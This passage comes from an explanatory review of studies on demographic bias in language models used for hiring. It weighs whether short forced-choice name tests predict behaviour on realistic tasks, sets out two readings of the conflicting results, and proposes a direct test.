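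The short test mostly didn't predict the results of the realistic tasks. The nine rank correlations averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. The realistic tasks didn't predict one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. Using the short test to pick the least biased of three Llama 2 models would have agreed with the realistic tasks in three cases out of nine, the same rate as guessing.

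The correlations with the short test come from only seven models, though. With so few, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.4 even when the true correlation is zero, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. It also used older models and a word-completion test, which is further from hiring than a forced choice between applicants. Even so, an auditor who claims that a model's choices from lists of names predict its behaviour in a company's software needs evidence from that software, or from something close to it.

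### Two readings of the conflicting results

On one reading, a model has a fairly stable preference, and formats differ in how much of it they reveal. Rozado's results fit this reading well, because women did better in both formats and the forced choice only widened the gap. Tan and colleagues' results also fit well, because much the same groups came out ahead whether the models compared résumés or scored them. If this reading is right, a forced choice is good at detecting a preference and its direction but poor at measuring its size.

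On the other reading, the model has no general preference. Its responses depend on the question, the wording and the other information in the prompt, and each combination produces its own pattern. The reversals in Nghiem and colleagues' salary results fit this reading better, as do the low correlations between realistic tasks in Lum and colleagues' study. A significant forced-choice result would then describe the model's behavior on that task but be weak evidence of its behavior on others.

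The evidence favours a mixture of explanations. Magnification accounts for many of the differences in size, while the reversals mostly involve effects close to zero or prompts that differed in several ways at once. Differences between models also contribute, since the clearest preferences for White names come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

A direct test would give current models the same lists under three instructions: pick one candidate, pick one or declare a tie, and rate each candidate separately. Vohra and Ravikiran left out the forced version, arguing that when applications are identical, position is the only systematic influence on a forced order. But for GPT-3.5, the candidates' group clearly had a systematic influence too. If current models usually declare a tie but still favour one group when they have to choose, the preference is real but weak, and an employer could avoid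 most of its effect by allowing ties. If the favoured group changes with the instruction, results from one format can't be assumed to hold for the others.
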